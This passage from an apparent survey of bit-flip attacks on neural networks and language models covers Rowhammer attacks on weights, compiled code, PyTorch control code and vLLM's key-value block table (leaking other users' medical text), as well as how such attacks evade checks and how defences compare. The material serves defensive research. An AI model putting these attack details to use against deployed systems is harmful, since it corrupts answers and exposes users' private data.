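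Chen and colleagues tested BitShield on ten full-precision executables against attackers who had full knowledge of the defence. The researchers simulated the Rowhammer flips, using flip densities from a survey of 40 real memory modules. They counted an attack as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without being detected or causing a crash. Without the defence, both types of code attacker succeeded every time and the weight attacker succeeded 96.2% of the time. With it, the code attackers never succeeded and the weight attacker succeeded 7.5% of the time.

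BitShield mitigated an average of 97.51% of attacks across two code attackers and one weight attacker, but only 92.5% of weight attacks. The weight attacker succeeded 24.8% of the time on a GoogLeNet trained on CIFAR-10. Its average success rate rose to 15.3% when it avoided more of the bits that affect the guard. BitShield increased running time by 2.47% on average and by 8.2% for the one network with 1,000 classes. At the standard setting, it raised no false alarms on the ordinary test images.

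An attacker who only wants an outage could set off the canaries on purpose. BitShield also leaves intermediate results out of its threat model, on the grounds that the program overwrites them for every input, so a flip there wouldn't last. That is reasonable for image classifiers but not for language models, which keep some of these results.

### Libraries and control code

Many programs leave matrix multiplication to a shared library such as OpenBLAS. *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, FrameFlip, that changes a decision in OpenBLAS's multiplication routine. Every model that calls the routine then gets wrong products, so the attack doesn't depend on the model. BitShield's checksum covers the executable's own code but not outside libraries.

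JITterFlip targets control code that runs on the main processor, while the graphics card does the model's arithmetic. Language-model services often use just-in-time compilation, which compiles parts of the model while the service is running and keeps the results for reuse. The control code picks the compiled version and sends the work to the card. Wang and colleagues attacked this code in PyTorch, which the popular serving program vLLM uses by default.

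They narrowed 181 source files to the 34 that affect those two choices, then used a program to rank the 36,861 points where the code takes one of two paths. Among the top 20 candidates for each goal, they found five places where a single bit flip corrupts the output and ten where it slows the service.

One kind of bit flip stops the card from receiving the right work, and the model writes gibberish. A second kind makes the control code reject a compiled version it could have used and take a slower but valid route, so the answer is correct but late. In Rowhammer attacks on four models with 4 to 8 billion weights, a single flip made requests take 97 to 125 times as long without changing the text, so an answer that normally takes two seconds would take over three minutes.

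No check of the weights or the answers can detect that slowdown. Wang and colleagues report that both kinds of attack also got past Forget and Rewire and LM-Fix. LM-Fix's test prompt might reveal gibberish, but its repair step searches for damaged weights, and these attacks don't damage any. An operator would also have to monitor response times, and check the control code to find the cause.

The flips were in the computer's main memory, so error correction on the graphics card wouldn't have prevented them.

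### The key-value cache

When a language model reads a token, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look back at it. Recomputing them for every new token would be slow, so the service keeps them in a key-value cache. vLLM divides this cache into blocks, here of 16 tokens, and keeps a block table that lists where each request's blocks are. The token at position p is in

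block number ⌊p / 16⌋, at place p mod 16

so position 37 is at place 5 of the request's block 2. The table might give that block's location as 9, or 1001 in binary. Flipping one bit makes it 1011, or 11, which may hold part of another customer's conversation.

Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) showed in *BlockJack* that this can go wrong in two ways. In one, the flip is in the attacker's row of the table, and the model answers the attacker using the victim's text. In their example, someone asking about flu received advice on stage 2 lung cancer, which was another user's diagnosis. Altering one entry was enough to leak such text in all seven models they tested, which had 1 to 9 billion weights.

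If the flip is in the victim's row, the model answers the victim using the attacker's text. One user described crushing chest pain, a numb arm and cold sweats. After the flip, the model no longer treated the case as an emergency and instead discussed food and stress, which the attacker had mentioned.

Wang and colleagues repeated this on 248 medical questions. Between 5.2% and 41.1% of the altered answers recommended less urgent care and still seemed to fit the question, depending on the model tested and which of five language models judged the answers. For Llama-3.2-1B alone, the rate ranged from 5.2% to 31.9% depending on the judge. The researchers had checked that the judges could spot an answer meant for a different patient, but that doesn't show that the judges can rate medical urgency.

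Those results come from overwriting the table in software. In a physical test on vLLM's CPU version, Rowhammer leaked text in three of ten attempts and altered an answer in eight of ten. To make the attack easier, the researchers used a privileged program to put the table in vulnerable memory and paused the service while they hammered. In separate trials, a placement method from earlier research worked only 11.9% of the time. They didn't attempt the attack on a GPU. On a busy service that has used every block, the attacker can't predict whose text a flip will expose.

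Other attacks alter the cached values themselves. Wang and colleagues cite one that flips a single bit in a block shared by several requests, and another, CacheTrap, that uses cached values to trigger behaviour the attacker chose. A shared block can outlast a single request, so BitShield's reason for leaving out intermediate results doesn't apply to shared blocks.

### Extending the protection

Guarding the weights makes the code a better target, but if the code is guarded, an attacker can return to the weights or target a library or the block table. BitShield's tests show part of this shift, since every attack that still succeeded went through the weights. A defender therefore has to trace back from the output to everything that can change it, including the checks and the values they compare against.

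Defenders can compare weights, compiled code and libraries with a known original because these stay constant while the service runs, but the block table changes with every request, so it has no fixed original. vLLM's and Sonar's developers responded to BlockJack with patches that keep a second record of which blocks belong to each request and reject any entry that doesn't match. The patches stopped the corrupted entries in the researchers' tests but add some work to every request. They check only where the blocks are, so they wouldn't detect a bit flip in the cached numbers.

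Giving each customer a separate copy of the service, with its own cache, prevents a bad table entry from reaching another customer's text. But the operator loses the savings from processing different customers' requests together, and a bit flip can still damage the answers within one copy.

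## What the attacks share and where they differ

The first weight modification attacks changed the answers of small image classifiers. Recent ones make a language model with eight billion weights name the wrong person as the first president. The table lists eleven attacks from 2017 to 2026. "Simulated" means the researchers changed the stored numbers in software.

| Year | Attack | Goal | What the attacker needs | Change | Number format | Test |
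|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Single bias attack | one image misclassified | weights, the image | one bias, by any amount | full precision | simulated |
| 2019 | Fault sneaking | chosen images misclassified | weights, labelled images | hundreds of weights or more, by small amounts | full precision | simulated |
| 2019 | Hong and colleagues' single flips | general failure | weights, or nothing for a blind attacker | 1 bit | float32 | simulated, with data from real memory |
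| 2019 | Rakin and colleagues' Bit-Flip Attack | general failure | weights, sample images | 13 bits in ResNet-18 | int8 | simulated |
| 2020 | DeepHammer | general failure | weights, sample images | 2 to 24 bits | int8 | real DDR3 memory |
| 2021 | TA-LBF | one image misclassified | weights, the image, sample images | about 7 bits | int8 | simulated |
| 2021 | ProFlip | backdoor | weights, sample images | 12 bits | int8 | simulated |
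| 2022 | Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues' class attack | one class misclassified | weights, images of each class | up to 14,400 weights, by up to 5 each | full precision | simulated |
| 2025 | Galil and colleagues' sign flips | general failure | weights | 1 to 10 bits in most tests | float32 | simulated |
| 2026 | TFL | false answers to chosen questions | weights, a small sample of text | 1 to 32 bits | int8 and bfloat16 | simulated |
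| 2026 | CoarseHammer | general failure | architecture | a median of up to 24 bits | int32 and float32 values in quantised models | real desktop memory |

The two attacks that ran on real memory both aim at general failure. That is the easiest goal to reach with the bit flips a chip allows, because many different combinations would cause it. Fewer combinations work for targeted attacks, although TBT's backdoor also worked in a Rowhammer test.

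### Few bits matter, and faults spread

In every number format, most bits can flip without much effect, but the dangerous bits are distributed differently. In a float32 VGG16, about 42% of the weights contain a dangerous bit, usually just one. In an int8 network, any bit can flip in most weights without harm, but a few weights matter a great deal.

The damage to a language model depends heavily on the type of bit flipped. Galil and colleagues found that 27 random sign-bit flips reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on their mathematics questions from 78% to 70%, while one random flip of a top exponent bit reduced it to 6%.

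The dangerous bits do so much harm because later layers carry the fault forward. When Rakin and colleagues limited their search to the first layer of a VGG16, 20 flips reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.06%, but when they limited it to the last layer, accuracy was still 84.61% after 20 flips. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* measures how far a fault spreads directly, by counting the intermediate values that change by more than 10% after a single random flip. In a ResNet-18, the median share of intermediate values that changed this much was 54% for flips in high-precision values and 1% for flips in int8 weights.

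Faults can also spread between tokens, so damage to one expert in a mixture-of-experts model can affect tokens that don't go through that expert. In a test by Galil and colleagues, one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used a damaged expert while processing the prompt. Its answer was gibberish from the start, although the first several tokens it generated didn't go through that expert. The fault probably spread through attention, which lets each new token draw on the corrupted results for the prompt.

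Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, recorded where the Bit-Flip Attack's flips land in an 8-bit ResNet-20 and how much of the accuracy loss each part accounts for:

| Part of the network | Share of the flips | Share of the accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 21.4% | 23.9% |
| Stage 1 (six layers) | 28.3% | 49.1% |
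| Stage 2 (six layers) | 24.0% | 20.5% |
| Stage 3 (six layers) | 21.6% | 5.6% |
| Last layer | 4.8% | 1.0% |

In a VGG-11, the first two layers took 38% of the bit flips and accounted for 76% of the lost accuracy. These shares probably overstate how much a layer's position matters. The first few flips of an attack remove the most accuracy because there is more left to remove, so more of the damage is attributed to any layer that the search picks early.

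The pattern also depends on convolution. Hector and colleagues attacked a network of four fully connected layers trained on MNIST, and none of the flips landed in the first layer. When the network was trained with one learning rate (the size of the training steps), all the flips landed in the last layer. When the rate was ten times as high, 56% landed in the second layer, 20% in the third and 24% in the last. Protecting the early layers therefore makes sense for many image networks but not for networks in general.

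### Finding the bits and hitting them

The Bit-Flip Attack, DeepHammer, ProFlip and TFL rank candidate changes by gradient, which requires the weights and some inputs. Fault sneaking and TA-LBF solve for all the changes together, which makes it easier to preserve the model's answers on other images. Sign flips require only a sorted list of weights, and CoarseHammer requires only the model's architecture.

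An attacker with less information has to rely on patterns that many networks share, and some networks don't fit them. Flipping the signs of two weights, chosen by their size and position, ruins a MobileNetV2 but barely affects an EfficientNet-B7. CoarseHammer has no target if a device keeps its high-precision values on the chip.

The attacks also differ in how precisely a flip has to land. The CoarseHammer paper compares eleven attacks on this point, two of them on code, and lists CoarseHammer as the only one that needs no exact bits. The comparison omits Hong and colleagues' blind attacker, who also accepts any flip, and a yes-or-no answer hides a wide range in any case:

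| Attack and victim | Bits that will do |
|---|---|
| Bit-Flip Attack, int8 ResNet-18 | a set of 13 bits out of 93 million |
| Blind attack, float32 VGG16 | about 1.3% of the weight bits |
| Flips in compiled code, full-precision ResNet50 | 2.6% of the code bits |
| CoarseHammer, six image and audio networks | 0.2% to 9.7% of the parameter bits |

By this measure, CoarseHammer isn't far from the blind attack on float32. Its advantage is that its target bits are next to each other, while the dangerous bits in float32 are at least 32 positions apart. The target bits are also in pages that an attacker can locate without reading the weights. Once such a page sits on weak memory cells, a flip is much more likely to hit a target.

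Who notices an attack depends largely on what it leaves intact. TA-LBF leaves almost every image except its target correctly classified. *SilentStriker* makes a language model's answers wrong but keeps its text fluent. After two sign flips, Qwen3-30B-A3B repeated one sentence offering to help with the solution, which any user would notice.

An attack that preserves more of a network's normal behavior usually has to make more changes to its weights, as the results for fault sneaking and T-BFA show. T-BFA's stealthy attack isn't weaker than the Bit-Flip Attack just because it needs 27 bit flips instead of 13. For this reason, *SilentStriker* omits PrisonBreak, an attack that removes a language model's safety restrictions, from its comparison.

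### Same attack, same network, different counts

Flip counts are hard to compare even when the goal is the same. Hector and colleagues trained five copies each of an 8-bit ResNet-20 and an 8-bit VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting weights. They ran the Bit-Flip Attack on every copy five times, each time with a different sample of 256 images, and recorded the number of flips needed to reach four levels of accuracy:

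| Accuracy to reach | ResNet-20, range over five copies | ResNet-20, average | VGG-11, range over five copies | VGG-11, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.6 to 9.0 | 7.6 |
| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 8.5 | 13.2 to 19.6 | 15.4 |
| 11% | 7.0 to 27.4 | 19.0 | 42.6 to 113.2 | 73.0 |

The ranges cover the means for the individual copies. At the usual goal of 11%, the toughest ResNet-20 needed almost four times as many flips as the weakest. Ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed this, because the copies' accuracy before the attack differed by less than one percentage point.

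The attacker's goal also changes how the two architectures compare. VGG-11 looks nearly four times as robust as ResNet-20 if the attacker has to reach 11%, but only about 1.2 times as robust if 75% is enough. Most of the extra flips come after the network is already useless. On average, the attack took 15 flips to get VGG-11 down to 25% and another 58 to reach 11%.

Those last flips are also the least predictable. For the toughest VGG-11 copy, the standard deviation over the five image samples was 3.8 flips at the 25% goal and 52 at the 11% goal. Hector and colleagues question why an attacker would go from 25% to 11%. A saboteur probably wouldn't, but most papers on the Bit-Flip Attack report the number of flips needed to reach the 11% goal.

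Published flip counts for ResNet-20 vary about as much as the counts for these copies. Rakin and colleagues reported a median of 10 flips in 2019, and the RA-BNN experiments used baselines of 20 and 28, all for the same attack on an 8-bit ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Differences between trained copies could explain this variation without any improvement in the attack or the network.

This also weakens some comparisons between attacks. DeepHammer needed 21 flips on a ResNet-20, about twice the 2019 median, but the two networks had different accuracies before the attack (90.7% and 92.3%), so they were different copies. A twofold gap is well within the range for copies, so the limits of real memory may not explain it. The similar gap on ResNet-18, 24 flips against 13, is better evidence that those limits increase the number of flips needed, because both networks started at 69.5% on ImageNet,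 which suggests that both teams used the same public weights.

Reported bit-flip counts can differ even within a single paper. Hector and colleagues point out that He and colleagues' 2020 paper on binarisation and clustering gives two averages for the same undefended VGG-11, 56.6 flips in one experiment and 16.4 in another. Hector and colleagues ran the original code and got results close to 56. A VGG-11 that He and colleagues later published fails after only 10 flips, but its weights are unusual because nearly all are close to zero, except for one per layer with a magnitude of about 3.

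A single large weight makes a whole int8 layer fragile, because flipping the top bit of any weight in that layer changes it by about the size of the largest weight. In the five VGG-11 copies that Hector and colleagues trained, no weight was much larger than the rest.

When a defence is scored by how many times it multiplies the number of flips needed, the score depends heavily on the baseline. Dividing by 16.4 flips instead of 56.6 makes the same defence look 3.5 times as good. He and colleagues' claim of a 480-fold improvement for VGG-11 uses a baseline of this sort.

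Training settings can also affect the flip count. A tenfold change in the learning rate shifted it by about 45 flips for the fully connected network and by almost 20 for VGG-11 (at a goal of 20% accuracy), but made no difference for ResNet-20. Changing how the starting weights were drawn shifted the count by at most 10 flips.

### Searching one layer or the whole network

A high flip count can also result from a poor search. Hector and colleagues added one convolutional layer to the front of their fully connected network. The Bit-Flip Attack put nearly all its flips in the last layer, as before, and the new network seemed about as robust as the old one. When they restricted the search to the new first layer, the attack needed over 50 fewer flips to reduce accuracy to 20%.

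The full search missed this because it chooses one flip at a time. Suppose the best flip in the last layer raises the loss by 0.5, while two flips in the first layer raise it by 0.3 each but by 2.0 together. The search compares 0.5 with 0.3, takes the flip in the last layer, and never tries the pair. Flips in the last layer also change the gradients of earlier layers. After ten such flips, the gradients in the first layer had risen sharply, so the initial ranking was a poor guide.

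Restricting the search doesn't always help. On the original network, without the convolutional layer, searching only the first layer took about 40 more flips than the full search to reach 50% accuracy. In the VGG16 that Rakin and colleagues attacked, the full search reduced accuracy to 10% with 15 flips, fewer than the 20 used on the first layer alone.

Language models vary in the same way. Galil and colleagues ranked weights by size, once in the first five blocks (groups of layers) and once in the whole model:

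| Model | First five blocks only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2 flips, 100% of accuracy lost | 7 flips, 100% lost |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 32 flips, 100% lost | 87 flips, 93.2% lost |
| Qwen3-4B | 30 flips, 2.3% lost | 14 flips, 100% lost |

Anyone who tested Qwen3-4B only in its first five blocks would have judged it almost immune to sign flips.

### What papers count

The papers measure the size of an attack differently. In one of Rakin and colleagues' runs on a 4-bit ResNet-56, the search made 23 flips but changed only 21 bits, because it flipped some of them back. The average of 1.4 flips for attacks on compiled code counts attempts. Zhao and colleagues count changed weights, and setting a float32 weight to an arbitrary new value usually takes many bit flips.

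*DeepNcode* (2024), which proposes an encoding to protect weights, repeated each attack 100 times per dataset but recorded the number of flips only for attacks that succeeded. If six runs out of ten succeed after 12 flips each and the other four fail, the average is still 12. CoarseHammer also leaves failures out of its medians, but gives the success rate beside them.

*Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) studies networks that classify graphs such as molecules. It gives every attack the same number of search rounds to make the comparison fair, but a round can flip several bits, so the attacks still differ in the total number of bits they flip.

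The number format also affects how many flips an attack needs. On one eight-billion-weight Llama model, *SilentStriker* needed about 20 flips to sharply reduce accuracy with int8 weights and about 40 with 4-bit floating-point weights.

*A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* tabulates results from many papers, including the number of bit flips for each attack. For defences with several results, it lists the best one. Such tables help readers find papers, but they can't show which attack is strongest.

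### Conditions for a fair comparison

Hector and colleagues recommend setting a budget or at least using several accuracy goals, reporting how the networks were trained, and running both full and localised searches. Adding the limits of real memory gives five conditions:

- **A fixed budget.** Every attack gets the same number of bit flips, and a run that misses its goal within the budget counts as a failure.
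- **Several accuracy goals.** The results show how far accuracy has fallen at different points, as well as when it reaches chance.
- **Repeated training runs.** The researchers attack several copies of each network with several data samples, and report the spread.
- **Local and global searches.** Each attack runs on the whole network and on single layers, and its best result counts.
- **Stated physical limits.** The paper says how many bits the memory can flip, in which direction and how many per page, and whether the attacker knows this before choosing bits.

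A shared budget makes sense only for attacks that make the same kind of change, because there is no way to convert the number of weights changed into the size of the change.

For the second condition, Galil and colleagues offer a convenient summary. With AR(k) for the share of accuracy lost after k flips, they average over all budgets up to N:

mAR(N) = (AR(1) + AR(2) + … + AR(N)) / N

Suppose one attack removes 90% of the accuracy with its first flip and nothing more with the next two, while another has no effect until its third flip, which removes 99%. The second attack does more damage after three flips, but its mAR(3) is 33%, compared with 90% for the first. An attacker who can't be sure that every flip will succeed would prefer the first.

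Repeated training is the hardest condition to meet. Even with five copies, the average of 19.0 flips for ResNet-20 has a standard error of about 3.3, so the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from 12 to 26. Training five copies of a large language model from scratch is far too expensive. Fine-tuning one model several times would be cheaper, but the resulting versions would share most of their weights and probably vary less.

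No comparison described here meets all five conditions. These come closest:

| Comparison | Fixed budget | Several goals | Repeated training | Local and global searches | Physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hector and colleagues, one attack on several networks | no | four | five copies | on two networks | no |
| Galil and colleagues, sign flips by size and position | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
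| The CoarseHammer paper, four attacks on six networks | 32 flips | two | no | no | yes |

Hector and colleagues come closest as far as the networks are concerned, but they tested only small ones, with a single attack that could flip any bit. Galil and colleagues used public models, so they had only one copy of each. They also compare their attack with the Bit-Flip Attack and ZeBRA at different flip counts, so the budget isn't fixed.

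The CoarseHammer paper offers the best comparison, rerunning three earlier attacks alongside its own. All four run on the same simulated memory, with 400 random layouts of weak cells for each network and each level of vulnerability. The paper reports results for a drop to chance accuracy and for a 10% relative loss.

Its design still favours CoarseHammer in one respect. The Bit-Flip Attack has to choose its bits before the weak cells are identified, and its search stops as soon as accuracy reaches chance. On four of the six networks, the search therefore produced only 6 to 19 bits, most of which the memory couldn't flip. A real attacker would keep searching and find more bits. DeepHammer chooses among the bits that the memory can flip, so its results are the fairer test of CoarseHammer's lead.

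## How well attack analysis guides defence design

Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues write that analysing attack variants helps defenders, but they leave out the steps in between. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. A variant shows which parameters, number formats or components fail.
2. Defenders protect those.
3. The next variant tests the protection and may expose something the defenders missed.
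4. Defenders protect that too, so each round leaves the attacker with fewer options.

The first three steps match the history since 2017 fairly well. The fourth is doubtful because it assumes that defenders can eventually reach the end of the list.

### Three protections and what came next

Quantisation removed the weakness that Hong and colleagues found in float32 exponents. But it didn't stop the Bit-Flip Attack or CoarseHammer, which targets the biases and other values that quantised models keep at higher precision.

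Analysis of the single bias attack had given defenders an early warning about the biases in 2017, but they didn't act on it.

ECC stopped the attacks on graphics cards until GPUThor flipped several bits in the same block. That failure has little to do with neural networks, since ECC protects all data alike. GPUThor didn't alter any weights, and ECC has held up better than quantisation against attacks that do.

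Checks on the weights also failed because attackers moved on to compiled code, shared libraries and the block tables of language models. Nothing in the earlier attacks on weights indicated that these would be targets.

Attack analysis correctly described each weakness, and protecting that weakness made the original attack harder, but the analysis was a poor guide to which weakness the next attack would exploit.

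### Defences fitted to known attacks

A serious objection to basing defences on attack analysis is that researchers may test a defence on the same published attacks they designed it around. Good results may then only show that the defence fits those attacks.

Some evidence from bit-flip attacks suggests that a defence designed against one attack may not stop another. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) reports that TA-LBF, which targets a single image, succeeded every time against a ResNet-32 with binary weights and against one with RA-BNN. Both defences came from work on the Bit-Flip Attack, which aims to make a network fail generally. Duan and colleagues found that structured attacks, which alter whole channels at once, sometimes did more damage to networks with older defences than to the undefended network.

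Research on altered inputs has a longer record of defences failing against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences. By then, researchers knew they should test against adaptive attacks, and the share of defence papers that did so had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences, in most cases reducing accuracy under attack to that of an undefended network.

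Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences with existing techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without redesigning it for the new one. Others had the attacker maximise a poorly chosen loss, so even a perfect search could have missed inputs that the network gets wrong. No single strategy would have beaten every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

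One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which outputs survive, so the gradient is almost useless to an attacker. Gradient searches then fail, but the harmful inputs still exist, and an attacker can look for them with methods that use only the network's outputs. There is a similar doubt about the tests of RA-BNN, which uses binary activations.

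Tramèr and colleagues don't claim that the ideas behind the thirteen defences are worthless. Some versions may improve robustness, but a strong adaptive test would have to show it.

The parallel with weight attacks holds well for defences that make a network harder to damage. Aegis, for example, gave clearly less protection once the attacker adapted to it. The parallel probably also holds for detectors that learn a network's normal behaviour, because an attacker can search for damage that looks normal to the detector.

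An attacker who alters inputs can usually change every pixel and try as often as computing time allows, whereas a Rowhammer attacker has to find a weak memory cell for every flip. Doubling the number of flips needed can therefore be a real obstacle to a Rowhammer attacker, although it makes no difference to someone who can write to the model file.

A defender knows the correct values of the stored weights in advance and can simply check whether they have changed. Someone defending against altered inputs, such as a photograph a stranger has just submitted, has no clean original to compare with and has to judge whether the input looks suspicious.

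### Checks that ignore the attacker's method

An integrity check compares the stored weights with a short value that the defender computed from the originals. If the check covers every weight, it doesn't matter whether the attacker picked targets by gradient, by size or at random.

The standard way to detect changes to a model file is a digital signature. The developer computes a hash of the whole file and signs it with a private key. Before loading the model, the machine recomputes the hash and verifies the signature with the matching public key. An attacker with write access could replace an unsigned hash along with the file, but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. The signed file should include the biases, scale factors and description of the layers as well as the weights. A signature only proves who released the file, so a supplier who plants a backdoor can still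 sign the backdoored model.

Once the model is in memory, the machine needs a check that it can repeat. RADAR, a defence from 2021, derives a two-bit signature from a checksum of each group of weights in a layer, according to Yan and colleagues. Two bits allow only four values, so a change that altered the signature at random would go unnoticed one time in four. (A checksum needn't behave randomly, and may catch some kinds of flip much more reliably than that.)

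HASHTAG, also from 2021, computes hashes while the model runs, but only for the layers its designers rank as vulnerable. It therefore depends on attack analysis again, and an attacker who knows the ranking could search the other layers for bits to flip.

### SANAI's hidden parity

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) adds a secret key and the ability to repair damage. Like ECC, it repairs flipped bits using parity bits, which are extra bits computed from the data. It hides these in the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, where they barely affect accuracy and take no extra memory.

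In one version, the top four bits of 24 weights form a message of 96 bits, with 32 parity bits that can correct up to four flips. The key disguises the parity bits and decides which weights share a message. The grouping matters because the Bit-Flip Attack tends to concentrate on a few places. With 500 flips in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Which weights share a message | Messages with more than four flips | Most flips in one message | Accuracy |
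|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring weights | 22 | 14 | 10.1% |
| Weights scattered by the key | 0 | 3 | 94.9% |

The repair scheme still depends on ranking the layers. SANAI flips random bits in one layer at a time, records how much accuracy falls, and protects the most fragile layers first. It can protect at most about 48% of a model's weights this way, because beyond that the parity bits no longer fit in the other layers and some have to be stored in the protected ones.

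A defence that protects only the weights it ranks as most important can fail if the ranking misses weights that an attack damages. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, SANAI corrected every protected message after 500 flips, but the network's accuracy was still 1.5% because the attack had also damaged weights among the 90% that were unprotected. In a language model, ranking layers by the size of their weights missed the small attention layers that attackers target, and the model collapsed as if it had no defence. A ranking that used gradients found those layers.

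An attacker who has the key can again place several flips in one message. On Qwen2-0.5B, 650 errors placed this way raised perplexity from about 18 to 1,170. Without the key, even 1,300 errors had no effect after correction. Rahaman and colleagues say the key offers light access control, not a cryptographic guarantee.

They also designed a hardware checker that covers all the weights as the chip fetches them. It groups the weights into blocks of 16. In each block, the top seven bits of every weight are the data (112 bits), and the lowest bits of 14 of the weights store parity. A flip in any one of those 126 bits triggers an alarm, and the software then has to repair the damage. In a simulated chip layout, the checker increased the area of a small accelerator by 0.41% and added no delay.

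Here the key only masks the parity bits by XOR, so an attacker who changes the data and parity together in a way the code allows will pass the check whatever the key is. This takes at least five exact bit flips within 16 bytes. Rowhammer falls far short of that at one usable flip per page, but an attacker who can rewrite the weights can do it easily. To detect that attacker, the check needs a value that nobody can update without the key.

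### A 16-bit keyed tag

A message authentication code provides such a value. It combines a secret key with the data to produce a short tag, and without the key nobody can predict how the tag should change when the data changes. Suppose a defender computes a 16-bit tag for every 512 int8 weights. The weights take 512 bytes and the tag takes 2, so the added storage is

2 / 512 = 0.39%

If the tag is ideal, the correct tag for an altered group is equally likely to be any of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values. The old tag, or any tag the attacker guesses, therefore passes with probability 1 in 65,536. An 8-bit ResNet-18 has 93 million weight bits, which make about 22,700 groups:

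| Tag length | Added storage | Tags for ResNet-18 | Chance of missing one altered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.20% | 23 kilobytes | 1 in 256 |
| 16 bits | 0.39% | 45 kilobytes | 1 in 65,536 |
| 32 bits | 0.78% | 91 kilobytes | 1 in 4.3 billion |

These probabilities don't depend on which weights the attacker chose or how many flips fall in the group. Spreading the flips over several groups makes detection more likely. With 16-bit tags, changes in two groups both go undetected one time in 4.3 billion.

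Repeated attempts help the attacker if the machine repairs each group and keeps running. After about 45,000 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed reaches 50%. At one attempt a minute, this would take about a month, and the operator would have received tens of thousands of alarms by then.

The tag should also depend on the group's position and the model's version. Otherwise an attacker could swap two groups along with their tags, or put back weights from an older release. The biases, normalisation values and scale factors need tags as well, or CoarseHammer's targets stay exposed.

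### What the tag leaves open

After an attacker flips a bit, the machine can give wrong answers until the next check. Suppose it checks every group of weights once a minute and answers 100 requests a second. A bit flipped at a random moment then goes undetected for 30 seconds on average, during which the machine gives 3,000 answers. Checking each group whenever the model uses it removes the delay but adds work to every answer. Most language models read nearly all their weights for every token, so they would have to check nearly every group each time.

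A signature check ends once the model has loaded. Tags can still be checked after that, but they cover only the stored weights, not compiled code or intermediate results. A separate scan of the memory would also miss a laser fault like the one Dumont and colleagues describe, because it leaves the stored weight intact.

The secret key is another weakness, because any machine that verifies a tag must hold the key, and the same key can produce new tags. An attacker who takes over the machine can steal the key or switch the check off. Keeping the key and the check in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the operating system can't read, makes both harder. A signature leaves no secret key on the serving machine, which needs only the public key, but an attacker could still replace the public key or skip the check.

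A tag can't restore the original weights. The operator needs a clean copy that the attacker can't reach, but repairing one group then means copying only 512 bytes. Moving the repaired weights is safer than returning them to the same weak memory cells, where the attacker can flip their bits again. An attacker who wants an outage can also exploit the time each repair or reload takes. Rahaman and colleagues describe RADAR and HASHTAG as raising an alarm without repairing anything, although the RADAR paper's title includes "accuracy recovery".

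### Three broad defences

Other researchers have tried to protect models against many kinds of attack without checking every weight exactly:

| Defence | Method | What it covers | Cost | Result against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObfusBFA (2025) | moves vulnerable bits to random positions | weights, compiled code and libraries | 6.6% more running time on a ResNet-20 | at most 22.9% of targeted attacks on weights succeeded |
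| PARDEF (June 2026) | reorders channels, corrects errors in the file, averages noisy runs | weights changed before loading | 1.4 to 5.3 points of accuracy; up to about four times the running time in the worst case | up to 69.7% of correct answers became wrong |
| BARE-AI (October 2026) | watches activations with counters on the chip | changes to weights while the model runs | under 3% more energy, under 4% more area, about 10% more delay | detected at least 93.8% |

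The last column measures something different for each defence, so it can't rank them.

**ObfusBFA** inserts parts that do nothing. In the model, these are neurons with all-zero weights and layers that pass their input on unchanged. In the code, they are no-op instructions. Adding three dummy neurons to an int8 layer with 512 inputs adds 1,536 bytes and moves every weight stored after them by at least that much. An attacker who flips a bit at a weight's old address then hits some other weight.

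Yan and colleagues' adaptive test was weak. Their attacker knew the old addresses and flipped more bits around each one, up to 11 positions away for weights, but the dummy parts can move a weight much further. The attacker also never saw the transformed model, and someone who obtained a copy could search it for new targets.

Yan and colleagues propose creating a new layout every ten minutes, which they consider faster than an attacker could respond. That may be too slow, because DeepHammer's final step, the hammering, took less than two minutes.

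ObfusBFA also assumes that random bit flips are nearly harmless. That holds for most int8 weights, but about 2% of the code bits in the compiled models that Chen and colleagues attacked were vulnerable. At that rate, 35 random flips in the code have about a 50% chance of hitting a vulnerable bit. ObfusBFA's search for vulnerable code covers only conditional jumps, the points where a program chooses between two paths.

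Its finding that code attacks caused no loss of accuracy is also less certain than it looks. The undamaged ResNet-50 scored 91.67% on ImageNet in one set of code tests and 87.50% in another, but 75.84% in the tests on weights. The first two scores match the fractions 11/12 and 7/8, which suggests that the code tests used very few images.

**PARDEF** begins by reordering and rescaling each layer's channels with a secret key:

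W̃ = P W Q⁻¹

where W holds the original weights, Q changes the layer's inputs and P its outputs. The next layer reverses P, so the network gives the same answers. This misleads an attacker who picked targets on a public copy of the original. It should do little against someone who reads the deployed file and computes gradients on it, because the sensitive weights are still there in a different order.

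PARDEF also stores the weights with one check bit for every seven data bits. In a test with 50 bit flips, the decoder repaired 64% to 70% of the damaged blocks and detected errors it couldn't repair in 29% to 36%. At most 0.6% decoded to wrong values without warning. While the model runs, PARDEF adds slight random noise to the weights, averages five passes, and takes a vote over 25 passes when the top two classes have close scores.

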